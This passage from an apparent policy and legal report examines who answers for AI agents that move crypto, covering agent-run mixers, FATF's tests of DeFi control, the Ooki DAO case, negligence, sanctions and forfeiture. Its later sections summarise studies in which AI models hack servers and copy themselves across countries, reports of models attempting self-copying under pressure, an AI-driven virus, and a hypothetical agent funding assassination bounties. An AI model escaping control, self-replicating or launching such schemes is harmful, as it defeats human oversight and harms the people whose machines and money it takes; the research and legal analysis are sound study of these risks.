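A developer who runs the server that holds an agent's private key is in the same position as Harmon was when he ran Helix. The law punishes whoever runs, directs or owns the business, and a person can do all three without handling any transaction. Mixers were automated long before AI agents, and Harmon did not have to approve each payment by hand to be guilty, which weakens the defense that the agent, not a person, made each transfer.

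The developer could instead put the key in sealed hardware, where no person can use it. The case would then look more like Storm's, and the developer would have a real argument that they don't control the money. Galeotti's policy covers software that only automates transactions between users, but an agent that holds a pool of customers' money, sets its own fees and picks the route for each payment does much more than that. The developer's position also weakens with each part of the service they still control, such as the website, the account that pays for the AI model, or the ability to update the agent's instructions.

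*Van Loon* would do very little to help a developer who can update an agent. Such an agent is not immutable, and the coins in its wallet can be owned even when nobody knows who owns them. The Treasury could also sanction the developer by name.

The developer's position is different if they only told the agent to earn money online, and it started a mixer after finding that people would pay to have their coins mixed. A developer who didn't know the service existed can't be guilty of transmitting money they knew was criminal. Prosecutors would also struggle to charge conspiracy, the charge they brought against Storm, because it requires an agreement between at least two people and an agent is not a person. Unless another human had joined in, they would have to charge the developer with running the business.

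That defence may fail once the developer hears from a victim or reads in the agent's weekly report that a customer holds stolen coins. If they then leave the agent running and keep the fees, they have done what prosecutors accused Storm of doing after the Ronin hack. Deliberately not reading the reports would not help much, because US courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely and took steps to avoid confirming it.

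An agent may also leave more evidence of its operator's intent than earlier mixers did. Prosecutors relied on forum posts and private messages to show what Harmon and Rodriguez intended. An agent's operator has usually written the agent's goals in plain language, and an instruction such as "find customers who can't use an exchange" would be damaging evidence at trial.

A careful developer could avoid most of this by preventing the agent from accepting strangers' money, or by shutting it down as soon as it began to. It is much less clear what prosecutors could do about an agent whose developer gave up the power to stop it, took no fees and told nobody about it. They would first have to find the developer, and then prove a crime without the evidence of profits, promotion and continued involvement that they relied on heavily in the mixer cases.

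## Decentralised finance with no identifiable controller

Financial supervisors, unlike prosecutors, need to find a person before any crime occurs, because they have to know whom to license. That is difficult when smart contracts perform the functions of an exchange or a lender. FATF published its most detailed advice on the problem in July 2026, when users had about $87 billion deposited in DeFi services, 85% more than three years before.

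FATF distinguishes the software from the "DeFi arrangement", which also includes the people, voting rules and daily operations around it. Its standards don't cover software, so a supervisor has to find out whether any individual, partnership, foundation or other legal body has "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement. FATF expects such a controller to meet the duties of a VASP if the arrangement provides a VASP's services.

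### FATF's three categories

| Arrangement | Do the standards apply? | What supervisors should do |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised, with controllers whom supervisors can identify | Yes | License or register it, and supervise it |
| Centralised, with controllers whom supervisors cannot readily identify | Yes | Keep looking, but treat it as unregulated in practice if they cannot enforce the rules |
| Truly decentralised, with no person in control | No | Reduce the risk through the regulated firms that deal with it |

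A service's description of itself does not determine its category. A lending service is centralised if a pseudonymous developer holds the only key to its contract, even if its website describes it as decentralised.

In practice, supervisors treat an arrangement with hidden controllers much like a truly decentralised one, relying on exchanges that check their customers and on issuers that can freeze stablecoins. The legal difference still matters because a hidden controller is breaking the rules, and supervisors can penalise that person if they later learn who it is. FATF says a country can, as a last resort, ban a high-risk arrangement that refuses to cooperate.

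### Signs of control on the blockchain

FATF defines control as the ability to take key decisions in an arrangement. It lists twelve signs of control, seven on the blockchain and five off it, and countries may add others.

An upgrade key is the most direct sign that someone controls a DeFi service. Many of these services give users a fixed address that passes their transactions to another contract, which contains the rules. Whoever has the upgrade key can replace that contract with a different one, including one that sends everyone's deposits to the keyholder. A power to pause the service in an emergency is weaker evidence of control. FATF says that such a power may not amount to control if the service discloses it openly, but that secret or one-sided access often does.

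A person can also have control without being able to rewrite the code. Suppose a lending service sells a borrower's collateral once the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. A borrower who has put up $10,000 in ether and borrowed $7,000 is below the limit, but a person who can cut the limit to 60% can force a sale at any time. A person who can choose the service's oracle, the source of the ether price the contract uses, has a similar power.

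Investigators can follow the fees. If a contract sends 0.05% of every trade to one address, $1 billion of trading brings that address $500,000. The payments do not prove that the recipient decides anything, but people usually want to spend their profits and may use an exchange to do so. FATF cites Forsage, a pyramid scheme whose founders sold it as a DeFi investment. They said all the income went to users, but part of the code sent money straight to wallets they controlled.

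Voting is harder to interpret. Many DeFi services are run through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with governance tokens, usually with one vote per token. A large holder, or a delegate who votes on behalf of other holders, may control the outcome. If only 10% of the tokens are used to vote, anyone with just over 5% of the supply can win every time.

### Signs of control off the blockchain

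Most people reach a DeFi service through a website or an app, whose operator can decide which tokens to show and which countries to block. FATF treats running the website as a possible sign of control. It also tells supervisors to look for companies that employ the main developers or own the brand, and for signatories (the people whose approval releases money or installs an upgrade).

Countries can differ on which parts of decentralised finance they regulate. In December 2025, a working group of Japan's financial regulator suggested that firms may need regulation if they offer apps that connect residents to decentralised exchanges. It thought that writing and launching an exchange's code might fall outside current law.

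A supervisor can use the ledger to see that someone has power over a protocol, but usually needs other evidence to find out who. For example, a multi-signature contract may show that three of five addresses approved an upgrade, but the supervisor needs a payroll record, a forum post or a seized chat log to identify the people behind those addresses.

### What 142 jurisdictions told FATF

| Answer to the 2026 survey | Jurisdictions, out of 142 |
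|---|---|
| Had assessed the risks of DeFi | 26 |
| Were in the process of doing so | 12 |
| Had identified no DeFi arrangement that qualifies as a VASP | 132 |
| Said their measures to reduce risk apply to DeFi | 44 |
| Had licensing or registration requirements for DeFi | 4 |
| Had licensed or registered any arrangement | 2 |
| Had taken enforcement action | 1 |

The fact that 132 jurisdictions found no controllers is poor evidence that DeFi has none. Only 26 jurisdictions had assessed the risks, so at least 106 of the 132 answered without a completed assessment. FATF attributes this to a shortage of technical expertise and to services that cross borders and often have no legal form.

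Some of the 132 jurisdictions may have nothing to find. The 12 largest DeFi services hold over 60% of all deposits, and North America and Europe account for roughly 60% of activity. A small country with few crypto users has good reason to spend its money on other risks. Still, FATF (2026) warned when it published the survey that DeFi may be a growing gap as banks and exchanges do more business with it.

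Regulators can license a service when the people behind it come forward. DerivaDex, the only DeFi arrangement operating from Bermuda, applied for a test licence there and received one. The licence limits the service to 1,000 active users, and an outside firm checks their identities.

### How few people control DeFi

Research on governance tokens supports FATF's suspicion that many services are less decentralised than they look. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, examined four services on Ethereum. Aave and MakerDAO make loans, Uniswap is an exchange, and Ampleforth issues a token whose supply changes with its price. The table shows the situation in October 2022.

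| Service | Addresses with governance tokens | Share held by the top 5 holders | Share held by the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 122,052 | 49% | 86% |
| Ampleforth | 25,885 | 57% | 94% |
| MakerDAO | 87,838 | 36% | 82% |
| Uniswap | 324,704 | 47% | 85% |

The shares had barely changed by May 2023. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also found that a few large holders govern most DAOs, according to DL News' *New Cambridge research finds ‘shocking’ concentration of power in DAO governance*.

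These figures probably overstate how concentrated control is. Addresses linked to Uniswap held 43% of its tokens. Uniswap had set aside 45% at launch for a treasury that token holders govern together, so much of that 43% may belong to no individual. Exchanges held between 3% and 22% of each service's tokens, and Born and colleagues could not tell how many belonged to customers.

Concentration is also hard to see when one person spreads tokens over many wallets or holds votes in several services. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) therefore maps addresses that hold governance tokens in more than one service. Control can also change hands quickly. An attacker can use a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to get enough tokens to pass a proposal that empties the service.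 Born and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that took $182 million from the stablecoin project Beanstalk in 2022.

Votes are better evidence of control than holdings, and delegates dominate the voting. Uniswap's top 18 voters had 14.3% of the tokens in circulation. That could often be enough to decide a vote, since studies of DAOs have found turnout as low as 5% to 10% of eligible voters. Uniswap's leading voter was the venture capital firm a16z, to which 125 holders had delegated their votes by May 2023. Aave's leading voter was a smart contract linked to the service. Born and colleagues could not identify 37% of the top voters across the four services in the first period they studied, or 46% in the second.

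An organisation whose members can vote to change how its software works cannot plausibly say that the software runs itself. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell to 87 cents after a bank that held some of its reserves failed. MakerDAO, which manages the stablecoin DAI, had about $3.1 billion in USDC. Within 48 hours its members had voted through emergency changes, including cutting the amount of DAI that users could create from USDC each day from 950 million to 250 million.

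Born and colleagues conclude that public data does not currently let regulators use token holders, developers or exchanges as entry points, because it is unclear who makes the decisions. Their data covers only four services and is more than three years old. Supervisors, unlike researchers, can also demand an exchange's customer records. The findings fit FATF's middle category best, since a small group often seems to be in charge but many of its members are not publicly identified.

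### The Ooki DAO case

The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, has tried to make token holders responsible as a group. From 2019 the company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. bZeroX charged fees and held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. The software kept working as before, and the fees went into the DAO's treasury.

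The CFTC said the founders expected the transfer to put the service beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, and sued the DAO. It accused the DAO of offering illegal trading, acting as an unregistered futures broker and failing to check its customers' identities. CFTC (2023) says its order also held the founders liable, both as people who had controlled the company and as members of the DAO.

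Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. Four industry groups and investors, including a16z, filed their own briefs.

Judge William Orrick ruled against the DAO on 8 June 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) sets out his reasoning:

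1. The law applies to any "person", and it defines the word to include associations.
2. On the facts the CFTC alleged, Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under both federal and California law.
3. Its token holders controlled the administrator keys by voting, and so controlled the trading software.
4. The DAO was therefore liable for running the platform.

The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. Orrick also ordered the DAO to shut down its website, which he thought might be the only way to enforce the ban on further violations. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023), the order also bound the companies that hosted the site or registered its address. These companies were easy to find, unlike most of the token holders.

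The decision carries less weight as precedent than the CFTC implied by calling it "precedent-setting". The court entered a default judgment, so it took the properly stated facts in the complaint as true, and no defendant had challenged them. Other judges would not have to follow a district court's ruling even if the case had been contested. FATF also considers the decision's weight limited.

Ooki DAO is also an easy case for FATF's purposes. The CFTC knew two of the people involved because they had first run a company under their own names. An anonymous team that launched the same software without a company would have been much harder to find.

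### Is the test too broad?

People in the industry worry that regulators will impose duties on those who cannot carry them out. The groups that filed briefs in the Ooki case raised the same difficulty three years before FATF's report, though they were addressing the CFTC's theory. They argued that token holders' votes did not involve the activities the CFTC objected to, such as letting users open positions. Orrick answered that the votes controlled the keys. The groups' interest in the outcome, which a16z's position at Uniswap illustrates, does not make their argument wrong.

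FATF's test for who controls a service covers more than holding keys. A controller may be anyone who can "materially influence" the service's main operations "and/or" who gains a significant economic benefit from them. Read literally, this could include someone who earns a lot from a service but makes no decisions about it. A website operator might have to identify customers even though they can reach the same contract without the website.

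FATF does not respond to the Ooki briefs, but it limits the test in several ways:

- Ordinary gains that many token holders share do not count as a significant economic benefit if the holders have no control or influence.
- Developers may contribute to a service without having real control over it.
- Websites that only compare prices or display data may fall outside the definition of a VASP.
- Supervisors should judge each arrangement by what people actually do, and in proportion to the risk.

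These limits should protect a student who owns ten governance tokens or a volunteer who fixes a bug, but they leave other people unsure whether the rules cover them. For example, FATF says that oracles are not financial services in themselves, but it also lists oracle providers among possible controllers. It tells countries to read the definitions broadly and lets them choose their own criteria, so the same website operator could need a licence in one country but not in another.

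The industry's objection is therefore a fair criticism of the wording but a less convincing description of what regulators do, because only two jurisdictions have licensed or registered any DeFi arrangement. Fear of a broad rule that hardly anyone enforces may still keep developers from useful work, but the survey points to too little supervision.

### Does control by an AI agent count?

FATF did not write its scheme for AI agents and does not discuss them as controllers, so we can only infer how it applies to them. An agent cannot be a controller because it is not a person, but the people behind it may still be controllers. Denmark's financial regulator, whose principles Born and colleagues summarise, holds that smart contracts carry out the will of whoever controls the software. The same is true of an agent if its operator can rewrite its goals, replace it or take back its key.

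A service can count as "truly decentralised", and so fall outside FATF's standards, even when a single AI agent has full control of it. Suppose an ownerless agent in sealed hardware holds the only upgrade key to a lending service with $50 million in deposits. The agent can change every rule, but the service would still be exempt because no person has that power.

A supervisor should be slow to accept such a claim. FATF already tells supervisors not to rely on an arrangement's description of itself, and it expects the creators of a decentralised service to explain which features make it decentralised. An agent's creators would have to show that nobody can still change or stop it. Until they do, it makes more sense to assume that the service has a hidden controller.

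Most agents that hold upgrade keys will have an operator. Suppose the operator lets an agent set a lending service's fee anywhere between 1% and 5%. The operator is a controller even if the agent picks every fee, because the operator chose the range and can take the key away. If token holders can vote to replace the agent, the supervisor should also look at who can win that vote.

Suppose a service has 1 million governance tokens, and holders usually vote with 100,000 of them. If 60,000 of those are delegated to an agent, it decides every vote with 6% of the supply. The agent's operator may own no tokens, but would have sufficient influence if they could tell the agent how to vote. Each holder can withdraw their delegation, but a holder with 200 tokens has little effect on the result.

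Agents would also make voting patterns harder to interpret. FATF advises supervisors to look for separate wallets that behave alike, but wallets belonging to unrelated holders might also behave alike if the holders use the same voting agent. Supervisors might still be right to ask about the company that supplies the agent.

DAOs held about $21.5 billion in their treasuries in May 2023. FATF counts the power to allocate a treasury's money as a form of control. Suppose an agent can spend $50,000 a week from a $20 million treasury, and three of five signatories can replace it. The supervisor should start with the five signatories. The agent's weekly limit matters less because they can raise it.

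The reasoning in the Ooki case would apply to a DAO only if it had human or corporate members. California law defines an unincorporated association as a group of two or more persons, so a DAO whose only token holders were ownerless agents would not qualify. Registration avoids this problem. Tennessee, for example, lets a limited liability company register as an algorithm-managed decentralised organisation, but its founders must choose to register.

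### Which sign leads back to a person?

The power to replace an agent or change its instructions is the best evidence of control. Operators have good reason to keep this power, because without it they cannot fix a fault or stop the agent from repeating a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's. But an operator may use it by logging in to a cloud service, which is not recorded on the blockchain.

Tracing fees is more likely to identify a person, provided that somebody withdraws the profits through an exchange. If the agent keeps everything it earns, the supervisor has to rely on evidence outside the blockchain, such as who registered the website's domain, who opened the account for the AI model and who pays for the computers. An agent could take over the payments, but a person probably set up the first accounts.

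If an agent has run on its own for years, the only leads to its creator may be the address that launched the contract and the source of the money that paid its first network fee. These links would not make the creator a controller under FATF's test if they had really given up all power over the agent.

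## Which person answers for what an agent's wallet does

A person who isn't a controller under FATF's test may still have to pay for the harm an agent does, or go to prison for it, because courts apply other tests. Suppose a principal tells an agent to earn money online. A stranger who has stolen $5,000 in stablecoins offers the agent a 3% fee to pass them on. The agent keeps $150 and sends $4,850 to two other wallets. Nobody connected with the agent knows the money was stolen.

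The victim and the police have six parties to consider: the principal, the firm that deployed the agent, the developer who wrote its software, the company behind the AI model, the wallet firm that signed the transfers, and the host that rents out the computers. One person may fill several of these roles.

### An AI agent is legally a tool

The term "AI agent" is misleading here because in US law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. People can sometimes escape a deal by showing that a human agent had no authority to make it for them, but that is harder to argue about a tool they chose and switched on.

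The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A principal can therefore owe money under a deal they have never seen. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Neither law helps a seller who can't find that person.

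*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases about companies that relied on software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and made the airline pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge allowed a claim to proceed that a company supplying software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. A company that deploys software can therefore be someone's legal agent, even though the software cannot.

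A California statute bars arguments like the airline's. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil case by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

### Negligence and faulty products

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is a poor defence, because the defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Agents have exceeded their instructions in several well-known incidents, so a deployer should expect it to happen again.

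Under one test of negligence, a deployer is negligent if they leave out a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of that harm, L (B < P × L). Suppose limiting an agent to approved addresses costs $100 of someone's time and removes a 5% chance of a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $250, so a careful deployer would set the limit.

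The victim in the example still has a difficult case. US courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. The thief had also taken the money before the agent touched it, so the victim would have to show that the agent's transfers made the money harder to recover. A claim for the $150 fee would be easier, because the principal has no good reason to keep a payment that came from stolen money.

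Under product liability law, the developer or the model company could be liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business. It does not cover purely financial loss but does cover the destruction of a consumer's data, so someone whose faulty agent erased the only copy of a private key might have a better claim than someone whose agent sent the coins to a thief.

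California is testing how far a model company's own duties extend. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that the company misled people about safety. If the court decides the case on how OpenAI ran its own tests, the ruling will offer little guidance on responsibility for a customer's agent.

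Wallet firms and hosts can rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by providing their usual services to the group responsible. A host would have a weaker defense if it kept renting machines to the agent after a victim sent it the ledger records.

| Role | What it could have done | Most promising claim | Main difficulty |
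|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Set narrower goals and limits | Contract, negligence or return of fees | Someone has to identify the principal |
| Deployer | Watched the agent and stopped it | Negligence | Financial loss alone may not be enough |
| Developer | Fixed a known flaw | Product liability | Free code may be exempt |
| Model company | Trained the model to refuse, or closed the account | Product liability or consumer protection | It may know nothing about this agent |
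| Wallet firm | Refused to sign | Breach of a regulatory duty | It may have no duty to look |
| Host | Switched off the machine | A claim based on what it did after a warning | An ordinary service is rarely enough |

### Sanctions apply even to innocent mistakes

If the stranger in the example was on the US sanctions list, the Treasury's sanctions office can impose civil penalties on an American principal, even one who did not know and had no reason to know that the stranger was sanctioned. Criminal charges require a wilful violation. The UK adopted a similar rule for civil penalties in 2022.

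Under the main US sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty as adjusted for 2025 is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an agent that makes many small payments, the total could be absurdly large relative to the amount spent. If an agent pays a sanctioned seller one cent 200 times, it has spent $2 and the theoretical maximum penalty is about $75.5 million.

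The office's guidelines greatly reduce this. In a case that isn't egregious, the starting figure for a transaction under $1,000 is $1,000, so the 200 payments come to $200,000. If the principal reports the violations voluntarily, the starting figure falls to half the total value of the payments, or $1. A principal who keeps good records and checks them therefore has a strong reason to report any violations.

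In 2020 the wallet firm BitGo agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions, worth $9,127.79 in total, by users who appeared to be in sanctioned places such as Iran and Cuba. BitGo did not hold those users' coins, but it had their IP addresses, so the US sanctions office, OFAC, said the firm had reason to know where they were. A firm can be liable under sanctions law even without reason to know, but officials are more likely to pursue one that ignored its own data than a principal whose agent was deceived.

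Enforcing sanctions law still requires a person within the government's reach. The law also covers only dealings with sanctioned people and places, and most thieves are not sanctioned.

### When nobody knew the money was stolen

The principal in the example has probably not committed money laundering in the US. The main federal offence requires a defendant to know that the money comes from some kind of crime, and no human in the example knew this. The AI model may have had enough information to work it out, for instance if the stranger's messages mentioned a hacked account, but a model cannot be guilty of a crime, so nobody committed the offence.

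Singapore's courts have had to decide, in a civil case, whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. In 2017 a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine led a customer's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the customer must have known the price was a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled against Quoine because the knowledge that mattered was the programmer's, and the programmer had not known about the fault. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, since its programmer decided in advance how it would respond. It fits an AI agent less well, because the person who tells the agent to "earn money" has made far fewer of its decisions.

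One answer is wilful blindness, mentioned earlier in the case of an agent that runs a mixer, but it does not cover a principal who never suspected anything. The US Supreme Court has also distinguished it from recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. A principal who launches an agent thinking it might do something illegal is reckless, but recklessness is not enough for a crime that requires knowledge.

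Other countries have a lower threshold for guilt. In the UK, suspicion that money is criminal can be enough. In Germany, people who are grossly careless in failing to recognise criminal property face up to two years in prison, and the Netherlands has an offence for people who should reasonably have suspected it. The principal in the example might be guilty in Germany if the agent had sent ten warnings that nobody read, but probably not if it had sent none.

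Governments can also punish poor supervision directly. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and was pardoned by President Trump in 2025. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had laundered anyone's money. The duty to maintain such a programme applies only to regulated businesses, so it does not cover everyone who runs an agent. Since September 2025, large UK organisations have been liable for fraud by their employees and other associates unless they had reasonable procedures to prevent it. This offence would also need rewriting for AI agents, because it requires an underlying fraud, which only a dishonest person can commit.

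Legislators could instead make deployers strictly liable, so that they answer for harm even if they weren't careless. Blycha and colleagues call this an open legal question and warn that deployers may stop using agents if they can't manage or insure the risk. They have some interest in making this warning because they are proposing a technical system to manage that risk, but insurers do need to know what an agent can spend and who controls it.

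Criminal law can reasonably leave some of this gap open, since few people would want to imprison someone for an accident they could not have expected. Civil claims can fill much of the rest if there is a defendant who can pay.

### Owners who are unknown, gone or never existed

If an agent has an owner who hasn't been identified, the law already has someone to hold responsible, and the difficulty is finding them. A court case can start without the defendant's name. In 2022 a New York court let the exchange LCX notify an unknown hacker by sending the hacker's wallet a token with a link to the court papers. It also ordered Circle to freeze about $1.3 million in USDC.

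If the owner has died, the coins normally belong to the estate. An executor who discovers the agent and leaves it running could become responsible for what it does next. If the owner was a company that has closed, its former directors may still answer for their own carelessness, but there may be nobody with a duty to switch the agent off.

If an agent never had an owner, another agent probably created it, but a person still started the chain. A victim would have to show that this person could have foreseen the harm, which gets harder with each copy that changes its methods or goals.

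### The argument that crypto gives agents new ways to do harm

Marino and Juels argue that these problems amount to "categorically new vectors of AI harm". They start from four properties of blockchains: no central authority can control them, nobody can change their records, users act under pseudonyms, and smart contracts let people trade without trusting each other. When an AI agent uses a blockchain, they say, three dangers follow:

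- **Autonomy.** Nobody may be able to stop the agent's transfers or contracts, or reverse the harm, even if everyone can see it happening.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to tell which agent is responsible, or whether an agent is involved at all. This would also make it hard to measure how common such harm is.
- **Automaticity.** An agent can hire people through a contract that pays them automatically. They don't have to trust the agent or know that it is software.

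In one hypothetical case, an agent launches a pyramid scheme, bets the proceeds on the deaths of politicians, then offers a bounty for killing them. Someone could act on the bounty even after the agent has stopped running.

Allen and colleagues explain how a contract could decide whether to pay such a bounty, using the milder example of vandalism at the Washington Monument. Before the crime, the vandal sends the contract a scrambled description of a detail that only the culprit would know in advance, such as a red balloon. Afterwards, the vandal reveals the description, an AI model compares it with news reports, and the contract pays if they match. The model's provider could refuse to judge such a claim, but it might not recognise a question about a balloon as part of a crime. The vandal is still a human who intended to commit the crime, so ordinary criminal law applies to at least one person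 involved.

Marino and Juels also discuss three opposing views. Some scholars think blockchains are easier to control than they suggest, because exchanges identify customers, issuers freeze stablecoins and some contracts have escape hatches. Marino and Juels accept that these controls make the dangers milder, and their proposed defences often depend on them. Others think fears about AI errors and misbehaviour are exaggerated, and still others think researchers will make agents safe enough.

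The third view is that agents are committing old blockchain crimes. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a huge scale, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals, such as getting money, that nobody asked them to pursue. The third view is right about most of the methods, since people have run pyramid schemes and mixers on blockchains for years. But an agent's fraud may involve no person with a guilty mind, which matters a great deal to a prosecutor even if the victim cannot tell the difference.

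There is much less evidence of agents that nobody can stop. Marino and Juels begin with the Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and Alibaba incidents, and in all three cases, people could still switch off the agent.

### Unstoppable agents and whom enforcement would reach

Allen and colleagues call an agent that nobody can shut down an "unstoppable autonomous agent". Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from its restricted environment and copy itself elsewhere. Allen and colleagues ask who counts as the operator when an agent funds, launches and runs services by itself. They write that it is unclear whom the present rules would reach if no human directs the agent's transactions.

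Who answers for an agent's actions depends partly on how the agent started. Someone who releases an agent intending it to steal has criminal intent at launch, and giving up control afterwards does not undo that. That person may be hard to find, but the law on their responsibility is clear. It is much less clear who should answer for an agent that escaped from a reasonably careful developer.

An experiment published in May 2026 showed that agents can copy themselves onto outside computers. A survey dated August 2026 nevertheless says that this "remains out of reach" and that agents can copy themselves only within one machine.

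### Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

In earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), seven leading models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep access. AISI scored these steps separately.

In tests for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told a model to break into a server, take its login details and install a working AI model there with the software needed to run as an agent. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

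| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a refusal | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 36 | 6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 36 | 81% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 36 | 33% | 46 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 48 | 33% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 47 | 19% | 77 |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their makers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on their own computers. These models installed a Qwen model instead. The Qwen models, which are free to download, copied their own weights.

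In a further test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the US and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness, no defences and a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers supplied its name. Finding such machines on the open internet would be harder. But the models were general-purpose, with no special training for the task, and stronger models have come out since.

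In all of these runs, a person told the model to break in and copy itself. The results are therefore strong evidence that someone could release a self-copying agent on purpose, in which case prosecutors would have a person who intended the act. They don't show that an agent would do this unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts, although another group found that over half the models it tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure.

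AI models may soon need much less equipment to copy themselves. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. A small model with nine billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

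According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a self-replicating network might take days to double in size, but would be difficult to shut down because it has no central point.

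An agent that takes over other people's machines doesn't have to pay for computing, so freezing its wallet would not stop it. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype virus, built by university researchers and the software company ServiceNow, that runs AI models on the computers it infects to find more victims. The owners of those computers would be victims rather than suspects.

### Can an agent earn its keep?

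An agent that rents its computers has to keep paying for them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express this as a break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(fees) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs are for running the AI model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, making crypto transactions, and repeating failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can cover its own costs, but its host can still shut it down.

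To survive, the agent has to create copies faster than people remove them. If 1,000 copies make 100 more in a day and hosts shut down 120, the total falls by 20. Qu and colleagues add a final level of independence, at which the agent can also rewrite its own methods when a website changes its rules or a source of income ends.

Some people think AI agents could soon support themselves, but there is little evidence of agents doing so for long. In one 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a great deal since, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. Benchmarks also rarely subtract an agent's running costs from what it earns.

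Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Air and colleagues estimate that the graphics processor that runs Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The agent's income would have covered the lowest price but not the highest, before any other costs.

The known market for agents' services is also small. Independent, listed sellers received $670 a day in x402 payments on Base, enough to rent between 14 and 28 of these processors. Actual independent sales may be much larger, and agents can get money in other ways, such as trading or theft.

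Some developers already build agents that stop running when their money runs out. Bankless describes Automaton, an open-source template from a project called Conway, whose software regularly checks its wallet, cuts back when the balance runs low and stops at zero. This design makes an agent depend on its earnings, but it doesn't show that the agent earns enough. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two runs in which agents with a Bitcoin wallet looked for income in a world simulated by another AI model. Such a test can reveal an agent's strategy, but not what real customers would pay.

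Investigators may be able to trace an agent to a person through how it shares its earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy of the agent keeps its own money, all copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy sends the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first. If 50 copies each sent $20 a month, the developer would receive $1,000 a month, and investigators could trace payments from any of the 50 to the same wallet.

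### Taking the coins without a defendant

In a civil forfeiture case, the US government sues the property, not a person. It must show that the property is more likely than not connected with certain crimes. It publishes a notice, and anyone who wants the property back must file a claim. An ownerless agent can't file one, so the government would probably win by default. A principal who came forward could try to prove they were an innocent owner, but would have to explain what the agent was doing.

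This procedure still requires that someone committed a crime. The stranger in the example stole the $5,000, so the coins are the proceeds of theft whatever the principal knew. But if the agent had tricked the victim by itself, and no person intended fraud, prosecutors might struggle to identify a crime. The victim could still ask a civil court for the money.

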